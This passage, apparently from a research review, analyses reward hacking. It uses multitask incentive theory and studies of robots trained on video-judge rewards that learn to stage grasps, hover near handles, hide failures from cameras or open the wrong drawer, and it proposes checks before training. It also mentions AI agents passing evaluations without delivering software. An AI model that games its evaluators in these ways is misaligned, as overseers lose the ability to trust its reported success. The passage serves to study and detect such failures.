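This extreme result requires that an hour of either task costs the contractor the same and that a careless job has no value. In a more general version, the best bonus for a perfectly measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much harder work on one task makes extra work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly extra unmeasured work gets harder. Suppose $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. If the tasks compete and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5. For example, writing thorough tests may make it easier for a coding agent to find bugs, so rewarding tests could improve reliability even if nobody measures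 reliability.

An AI policy has limited time and output length, though it doesn't get tired. In RLHF, the closest equivalent of a smaller bonus is a larger KL penalty, since halving the reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty. The equivalent of a fixed wage is a reward that is the same for all behaviour, which would leave the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

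The multitask model also covers staging. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a worker whose measured output is the sum of real work and manipulation, although only the real work has value. Suppose $e$ units of either cost the worker $e^2/2$. If the employer pays 1 for each unit of measured output, the worker does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the total cost is 1, so there is no surplus. If the employer pays 0.5, the worker does half a unit of each. The real work is then worth 0.5 and the total cost is 0.25, which leaves a surplus of 0.25.

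Holmström's best-known case is Wells Fargo, where some managers met sales targets by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an AI agent with a similar choice. The agent divides fixed computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises its proxy score, such as passing performance evaluations without delivering the software.

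Field evidence also points to neglect. Critics of paying teachers for test results have long warned that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* compared performance pay based on objective measures with pay based on subjective evaluation. Both raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, but objective pay harmed students' socio-emotional development, and subjective pay did not have the same effect. Subjective pay works like a control reward, showing that test scores could rise just as much without that harm.

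### Splitting one unit of effort

The damage a badly weighted reward does depends on how the parts of a task combine. Suppose a policy divides one unit of effort between a visible part, which gets $a$, and a hidden part, which gets $1-a$. The true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{1-a}$. Because of the square roots, each extra bit of effort on a part helps less than the one before, so an even split is best and gives 1.41.

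Now suppose the reward gives the visible part $k$ times its proper weight. The policy maximizes $k\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{1-a}$, so it shifts effort until a little more would raise the reward equally in either part:

$$\frac{k}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-a}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

If the reward triples the visible part's weight, the split of effort moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1. The reward rises from 2.83 to 3.16, while the true value falls from 1.41 to 1.26. The last column below instead sets the task's value equal to the smaller share of effort, which assumes the task is only as good as its weaker part.

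| Weight on the visible part | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Value if the parts add up | Value if the weaker part decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| Hidden part left out | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Tripling the weight reduces the value by 11% if the parts' contributions add up and by 80% if the weaker part determines the value. Many real tasks are closer to the second case. For example, CUDA is useless without working drivers, however carefully the assistant installs it.

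Growing ability can mask the loss. If training also gave the policy a quarter more effort to spend, its 0.9/0.1 split would produce as much total value as the original even split, assuming total value is the sum of the two parts' values. At the 0.9/0.1 split, the hidden part would return to its original value only if total effort rose to five times its original level. An evaluation that measured only total value would miss the decline in the hidden part.

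Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the multitask model to AI systems with any number of parts. They assume that a policy follows the reward to some degree $\lambda$ and the designers' true objective otherwise. A part with true weight $w_i$ and reward weight $r_i$ has the distortion index

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda).$$

Parts that the reward misses have the lowest index, $1-\lambda$. Developers could estimate these indices before deployment to see which parts are most at risk, since a reward model is easier to inspect than how a manager forms opinions.

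However, the index is reliable only for comparing parts. An index above 1 doesn't always mean that a part gets too much effort, although Wang and Huang state that it does. Take three equally valuable parts with reward weights of 1.2, 3 and 0, set $\lambda$ to 0.5, and keep the square roots. The indices are 1.1, 2 and 0.5. The share of effort going to the part with index 1.1 still falls from 0.33 to 0.22, because the part with index 2 draws effort away from it.

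They also conclude that neglect is inevitable whenever an evaluation misses some part of quality. This assumes that each part improves only through effort spent on it. If hidden and visible parts improve together, as when tests expose bugs, a reward can omit the hidden part without causing neglect.

Effort can also shift abruptly. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate goal can make a policy stay there permanently. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so staying at the intermediate goal earns more on average. Similarly, a robot rewarded slightly for holding a cup over the sink might never wash it.

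### How bad an omission can get

In the effort example, leaving out the hidden part can't push value below 1 when value is the sum of the parts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when there is no such floor. Their condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. Optimizing a fixed incomplete reward will then eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Effort on the hidden part can't fall below zero, so the damage there is limited, but a robot that could break the refrigerator to save time could do more damage.

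Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to keep every unlisted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes. The other is to keep changing the reward. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of the shared resource. At the 0.9/0.1 split, a little more effort does three times as much good on the hidden part as on the visible part. They prove that small gains in the reward are gains in true value if the reward covers the most sensitive attributes and the system wastes no resources. The designers must then update the reward before the policy moves too far. In the effort example, the designers would reward the hidden part until the split was even again.

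To update the reward, someone has to check the neglected parts, which a judge who sees only the log cannot do. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining many easy judgments based on partial observations with some laborious ones based on the full record. For the software assistant, developers could judge most installations by the log and test a random few by running a program that needs CUDA.

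## Robots that appear to succeed on camera

People who judge a robot from video can mistake a failure for a success. The best-known example appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the method of Christiano and colleagues. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video clips. The robot instead learned to put its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp in the clips.

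From a single viewpoint, a hand around a ball can look nearly the same as a hand in front of it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this changed the evaluators' observations, so a real grasp and a staged one no longer looked alike.

OpenAI published an animation of the behaviour and a few sentences about it. The post doesn't say how many training runs produced the behaviour, or how often the robot really grasped the object before and after the researchers added the lines. The case shows that a policy can learn from human comparisons to stage a success, but not how common this is. It also shows that new feedback is a limited safeguard, because the robot learned the trick even though people kept comparing new clips as its behaviour changed.

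### Turning video into reward

In 2026, the judge is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset, a benchmark and two VLM judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. From a video of a whole attempt, each judge grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model of the same name that estimates progress and success at every frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the better attempt at the task.

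SOLE-R1, from Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, writes out its reasoning before it scores each frame. Its input is the goal, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous score. It describes what has changed and then gives a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward at that step is

$$r_t = \psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t, -c, c),$$

where $\psi$ sets the scale and the clipping keeps the score between $-c$ and $c$. If the robot acts more often than the model scores frames, the rewards in between come from linear interpolation.

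This formula rewards the level of progress at every step, so a robot can accumulate a high total by reaching a promising position and staying there. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, $\psi$ is 1 and the clipping has no effect. One robot hovers beside a drawer handle from the fifth step on and never opens the drawer. It scores 60 at each of those steps, for a total of at least 960. Another scores 20 for 15 steps while it works the handle loose, then 100 for five steps with the drawer open, for a total of 800.

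Rewarding changes in progress would prevent this. If both robots started at 0 and future rewards were not discounted, the first would earn 60 and the second 100. Schroeder and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, known as potential-based shaping, but found the simpler formula sufficient.

### Full marks for a closed drawer

Lee and colleagues give three examples of a VLM misjudging videos of real robots. The VLM was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. In one video, the gripper slipped to the right of a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it only 2. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The model gave it 5, although the monkey was still hanging above the towel in the last frame.

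The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly, but for the drawer that stayed closed, it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. For the drawer that opened, its description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp". Lee and colleagues suggest that the model inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence when it described the closed drawer. Such a judge would reward a policy for approaching a handle in the usual way, whether or not the drawer moves.

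They also trained policies on a real robot arm, using the same starting policy, algorithm and number of steps with each source of reward. A person's verdict on each attempt served as the control reward. These are the success rates over 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
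| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person could partly be chance, but the gap between Gemini and the person on the monkey task is too large to be explained by chance. The robot could learn the task, so the problem was the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the robot exploited false successes or got too little credit for real ones. Luo and colleagues also found that training on RoboReward or Robometer can make a robot act on the wrong object more often even as its success rate rises.

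### Perceived and true success

Schroeder and colleagues measured both the judge's score and the robot's real success. They trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a microwave, pulling a lever and picking up a can. Most tasks were in simulation and six were on real robots. The robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations, so the judge's score was all they could learn from.

The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. At least 17 tasks were learnable with SOLE-R1 but not with GPT-5, so the robots' physical limits cannot explain those failures. Robometer, RoboReward and a similar judge called ReWiND led to success rates above 40% on four tasks in one simulator and near zero elsewhere. The success criterion was lenient, since lifting an object for a moment and then dropping it still counted.

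For each task, the researchers compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score in each episode, averaged over episodes. True success is calculated the same way, but from the reward according to the simulator or an outside measurement. They sorted the failures into two groups. In reward-hacking failures, perceived success is high but true success is low. In signal-limited failures, both are low, and the reward is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

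Most failures under GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking. Prompting the Gemini models to give conservative estimates when in doubt didn't prevent it. Under SOLE-R1, most failures were signal-limited. The robots hovered near objects or kept tapping a handle, and their scores stayed low.

Occasional errors by the judge can produce high perceived success even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit them, because the measure takes the highest score in each episode. If a judge wrongly gave full marks to 5% of frames at random, 64% of 20-frame episodes would contain at least one such frame, even with a robot that had learned nothing. A rise in perceived success during training is better evidence of exploitation.

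Longer training will probably strengthen the false behaviour if a policy is exploiting the judge, but it might help if the signal is too weak. A few demonstrations or more frequent scoring might also help with a weak signal.

### What the judges missed

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
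|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Took closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These are shares of each judge's failures, so they don't show which judge made the most errors. The 100 attempts are spread across all the judges, so small differences in the table mean little. The large difference in reported successes fits the other results. GPT-5 and the Gemini models sometimes mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a nearby gripper for a grasp, and policies learned to create such views.

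SOLE-R1's most common error was missing a brief event, such as a latch releasing or a button going down. These events change few pixels and can happen between two scored frames, while a gripper beside a handle stays in view for many frames. A judge that rewards the gripper's position but misses the latch gives the conspicuous part of the task too much weight relative to the event that determines success. SOLE-R1 usually gave only moderate scores for closeness alone, but as the drawer example shows, a moderate score at every step can be enough to keep a robot hovering.

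This is close to the pattern that would confirm exploitation of an overweighted event, but the study didn't vary an event's visibility while keeping its importance the same. Brief events are also harder to discover by random movement, so a robot might learn them slowly even under an accurate reward.

To teach SOLE-R1, the judge, about failure, the researchers had added random actions to simulated demonstrations, which produced missed grasps and dropped objects. In one test, they trained a version without these failures. Its training data still included demonstrations with some segments played backwards, so it could learn that progress sometimes falls. Robots trained with this version hacked the reward substantially more often, by hovering near objects, lining up with them or hiding their failures from the camera.

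A likely reason is that in successful videos, a gripper that reaches a handle almost always goes on to pull it. Reversed videos don't break this association because they never show a gripper pulling at a drawer that stays shut.

### A rising score with no success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using a VLM to detect success from video. Across five training runs, the VLM's reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The VLM often signalled success while the robot was still picking up the nut. In a later comparison on four tasks, including this one, policies trained on true rewards peaked at around 60–80% success, so the task was learnable.

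Their repair, called Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction. People provide a few successful demonstrations and mark when each one succeeds. The method cuts every demonstration off at each possible point, which gives many videos of unfinished attempts. A second VLM looks at the judge's mistakes on these videos and proposes a new instruction, which the method keeps if it improves

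$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

On a task of picking up a can and putting it in its place, three demonstrations were enough to cut the judge's false positive rate, the share of unfinished attempts it accepts, from 26.1% to 0%. Its true positive rate, the share of finished attempts it accepts, fell from 100% to 68.8%.

The formula gives the original instruction a score of 0.749 and the new one 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.000, although a robot could learn nothing from it. The search can get stuck on such instructions, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result.

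Policies trained with the new instruction did better on the can task, although the judge now missed almost a third of finished attempts. Suppose the error rates on these cut-off videos applied to whole episodes and the errors were random. A policy with success rate $s$ would then earn an average of

$$0.261 + 0.739s \quad\text{before the repair, and}\quad 0.688s \quad\text{after it.}$$

Going from no success to complete success would raise the average reward by 0.739 before the repair and 0.688 after it, so the original instruction would reward improvement slightly more. But the original judge's errors clustered around certain moments, such as the pick-up, which a policy can learn to reproduce. Random false positives would make training noisier without favouring any particular behaviour. The repair probably helped mainly by removing false rewards that a policy could reliably earn.

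The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and on par with a hand-written success test. But the false-positive rate of zero applies only to unfinished versions of successful demonstrations, and a policy in training will reach many states that no demonstration contains. The search can also tailor an instruction to the VLM's errors. One instruction referred to a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red in the videos. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction may stop working if the visual conditions change.

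### Do reasoning judges solve the problem?

Making a judge explain its scores doesn't prevent exploitation. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote a short explanation before each score, but most failures in policies trained on those scores were reward hacking. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without written reasoning, its rewards became flatter and noisier, and a larger share of failures were signal-limited. Reasoning seems to help SOLE-R1 mostly by making it better at detecting small steps forward.

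Newer models still miss most setbacks. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators had marked when each robot gained or lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall accuracy at telling gains from losses when comparing two moments from one video. It detected 36% of the losses, and 33% of the losses it reported were real. When given the whole sequence, it detected only 24% of the losses, but 74% of those it reported were real. From one camera, SOLE-R1 detected 49% of the losses, but only 15% of those it reported were real.

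In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over, which reduced its true progress to zero. Of the nine judges shown for this video, five lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the accident.

Many judges' scores partly track elapsed time. On videos where progress reversed or the task remained unfinished, scores from nearly two thirds of the judges usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Their training labels encourage this. Robometer, for example, is trained on successful demonstrations in which frame $t$ of $T$ is labeled with progress $t/T$. A robot that keeps wiping with an empty gripper could then earn rising rewards without removing a stain.

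Final scores were more reliable. On each task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by using a judge to choose among finished attempts instead of rewarding every step. However, Liang and colleagues did not train policies on these scores, and training would push a policy toward attempts that the judge overrates.

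### Extra cameras and missing evidence

A second camera would probably have exposed the fake grasp of 2017, since the hand would have had to look right from both angles. In the November benchmark, extra cameras improved the accuracy of SOLE-R1 and of all four versions of Robo-Dopamine, another judge. A poor main view plus two other cameras worked better than a good view alone. These judges take each camera's view as a separate input. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

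Extra camera views can also make a model worse at judging success. When Schroeder and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini with different inputs, an outside camera alone worked better than an outside camera plus the one on the robot's wrist. The gripper often blocks the wrist camera, and with combined views the models' outputs sometimes described several robots.

Adding cameras does not settle what a judge should do when none of them shows the result. None of the 27 judges could report that it lacked evidence. When shown two moments from a view with no evidence about the task, most reported progress, so a policy could learn to seek out such views.

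Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, propose withholding credit in these cases. They trained models that generate videos of robots at work and found that the models could score well by hiding defects behind blur or by showing little movement. Their judge first describes a video without seeing the task instruction, so the instruction cannot influence the description. It then checks the description and selected frames against a fixed list of requirements.

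The judge grades task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$, each with a maximum of 1, and combines them as

$$(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P).$$

By this formula alone, a clear and plausible video in which the robot does nothing useful would earn 0.30. An extra rule sets the reward to zero if the task failed or if the video doesn't show something essential. Such a rule would have removed the benefit of blocking the camera in 2017, provided the judge detected that the view was blocked. However, a real success out of view also earns nothing, so a policy with poor cameras may get too weak a signal. Li and colleagues refined their judge on 180 videos, including 80 examples of hacking and controls, so its results on those videos may not carry over to new tricks.

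### Training judges on failures

Training on examples of failure helps judges recognise similar failures. Lee and colleagues added artificial failures to the training data of the smaller RoboReward judge by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not followed, or by cutting the videos short. When they removed these failures, the judge's average error across the benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on a five-point scale. Its error barely changed on the one kind of robot whose real failures remained in the training data.

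Robometer can learn from many real failures because they don't need a progress score for each frame. Its training pairs a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and teaches the model to prefer the success. It also assigns zero progress to videos of a different task. However, comparing whole attempts doesn't identify the moment when something went wrong.

A judge trained on failures can still miss new ones. VLAC-Cut learned from videos of failures, setbacks and recoveries, and in the November benchmark it was the best specialised single-camera judge at detecting when a robot lost progress. But it still gave a score typical of success to half of the failed attempts in which the robot either moved correctly without having any effect or broke a requirement, such as where to put an object.

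A policy in training keeps producing new failures, so developers would need to add them to the judge's training data, with correct labels, as they appear. More labels based on the 2017 camera's footage would have repeated the same mistake unless the evaluators could judge depth. For a drawer, a sensor that measures how far it has opened could provide labels that don't depend on the camera.

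## A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A camera judge can also go wrong when everything it needs is in view. In *CriticHack*, released in October 2026, Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on rewards from Robometer, one of the video judges described above. The robot got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also became more likely to open the upper drawer instead. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the second change.

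### Two tasks and a control reward

In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. Any other failed attempt, such as one that moves neither drawer, is an "other failure". The stacking task is to put a bright red cube on top of a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, stands nearby. The decoy is either blue or almost the same red as the target, and stacking it instead of the target is a wrong-object failure. A program assigns these labels from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward models never receive.

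The robot uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimate of the probability that the task had succeeded by the last frame. The control reward, called completion, was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Both kinds of run started from the same policy, which had been trained only on demonstrations.

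### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The researchers tested every trained policy on the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
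| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend three to five points in each direction, so the small rise in wrong-object failures under completion may be due to chance. The published recipe rewards predicted progress at every step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, the estimate crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

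Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs that used Robometer as the reward and changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points in the five that used completion. If the reward made no difference, the two groups would separate this cleanly less than 1% of the time. Three more runs with each reward gave the same separation. Both groups of policies moved about equally far from the starting policy, so heavier training doesn't explain the difference.

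Results from a second starting policy show where the new outcomes came from. Over five Robometer runs, Luo and colleagues compared attempts on the same seeds before and after training. Among attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one. This second policy had already had some training against both RoboReward and Robometer, so the first policy gives cleaner evidence of Robometer's effects.

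The effect carried over to a real robot arm. The researchers tested the starting policy and three policies trained with each reward on a matching cabinet, with no further training and 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials under the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with completion, but with only 120 trials per condition, Robometer's gain could be due to chance.

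### Why the usual checks pass

Developers commonly trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures and the success rate rises during training. Some evidence supports relying on accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks using reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the models' accuracy on unseen videos and the robots' eventual performance.

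The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than chance.

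The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures, so $\lambda$ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

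To find out whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names, the researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. These are the average scores:

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
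| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores drop sharply when the instruction describes a different kind of task, but they barely depend on which drawer it names. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher than those that had opened the top one. RoboReward's scores had the same error.

Liang and colleagues, who introduced Robometer, tried to prevent this by assigning zero progress to videos of a different task. But two tasks drawn from a collection of a million videos usually differ in much more than which drawer moves, so the model could probably learn to reject most of these pairs by recognising the kind of task.

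An independent test also found that Robometer is weak at matching videos to instructions. *TOPReward* (2026), which introduced a rival reward model, scored videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions and measured how much of the reward fell on the correct one. The share was 0.149 for Robometer and 0.420 for TOPReward, with 0.05 expected by chance.

Robometer does better on other tests. In the November benchmark, some failed attempts had no effect or broke a requirement. Robometer gave few of these a score typical of success, whereas TOPReward gave such a score to at least half. In the original Robometer experiments, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, and the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object. An average over many tasks may therefore be a poor guide to results on a particular cabinet. Wrong-object failures can also become more common even when they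 score lower than successes.

### When an outcome becomes more common

Training with a KL penalty changes the frequency of an outcome according to how its score compares with the scores of other outcomes. Write $\tau$ for an attempt, $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\left[r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

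At the best policy, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise this total. The quantity in square brackets must therefore be the same for every attempt, which gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is known as an exponential tilt. If one attempt scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

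Adding up the attempts that share an outcome $c$, such as success, gives that outcome's new frequency:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Under weak optimization, $\beta$ is large, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Write $\bar r_c$ for the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ for the mean over all attempts. Then

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

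An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean and less common if it is below. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with users' false beliefs.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave the starting policy's successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The mean over all attempts was 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With $\beta = 2$, the approximation gives:

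| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 64.0% |

Most attempts achieve little, so the mean score is low, and anything that resembles opening a drawer scores well above it. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both become more common, although successes score slightly higher.

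The problem would be smaller with a more capable starting policy. Suppose the scores stayed the same but the policy began with 80% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 6% other failures. The overall mean score would then be about 0.61, and weak optimization would barely change the share of wrong-object failures.

Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average scores. If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, training can turn successes into wrong-object failures. True success then falls, as it usually does in overoptimization. This happened when Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a small component that chose among 24 noise sequences for it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

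The formula is only approximate for the main training runs. They limited the size of each update instead of solving for the optimum, and they could produce new behaviour, whereas the formula's tilt only changes how often existing behaviour occurs. The researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the mean reward matched the gain from training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight Robometer runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula got the directions right but underestimated the growth in wrong-object failures. Only the directions could be predicted before training, because calculating the sizes requires the reward gain from training.

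### Three placements of two cubes

The stacking task tested such predictions before training. Its starting policy mostly picked a cube by position rather than colour, so if training makes the policy favour the decoy's position, decoy stacks replace target stacks. Both score well above attempts that stack nothing, so the important comparison is between the scores of decoy and target stacks.

Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues used this preference to make a prediction for each of three placements:

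| Placement | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The 0.45 is an average across near-red decoys, which scored 0.67, and blue ones, which scored 0.17. In the first placement, training on the simulator's record of success eliminated decoy stacks, so the robot could learn the task. In the other two, Robometer training raised the success rate to 88% and 84%, so swapping the cubes made a harmful reward useful.

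The predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 while the mean over all attempts was 0.34, so the drawer task's rule, which compares wrong-object failures with all attempts, would have wrongly predicted growth in decoy stacks. The researchers chose the comparison before training, after checking how the starting policy behaved when the cubes changed places. Anyone applying the method to a new task would have to do similar work.

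In the third placement, a policy that could choose separately for each colour of decoy would earn more by stacking the near-red decoy and avoiding the blue one. The researchers assumed instead that the policy would learn one preference for position and apply it to both colours. If so, the low scores of blue decoys should also discourage the policy from stacking near-red ones, and the result matched this prediction.

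### A check before training

The growth condition needs only data from the starting policy, so developers can apply it before training. They run that policy, label each attempt, score it with the proposed reward, and compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of competing attempts. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check used 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, about a tenth or less of one training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can assign them by watching the videos.

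Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. It correctly predicted growth in five and no growth in the other four. They made seven of these predictions before training. But the nine combinations cover only two tasks, and eight use some version of Robometer, so the result may not extend to other robots and reward models.

The check also revealed a warning sign in real video. In the starting policy's trials on the physical robot, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34). The mean across all trials was 0.10.

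Comparing wrong-object failures' mean score with the overall mean is probably more useful than checking whether successes outscore those failures. In five of the runs that trained only the choice of noise sequence, the difference between the two means had a correlation of 0.80 with the failures' subsequent growth. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that growth. Five runs are few, but the result agrees with the formula, under which a failure can grow while successes still score higher.

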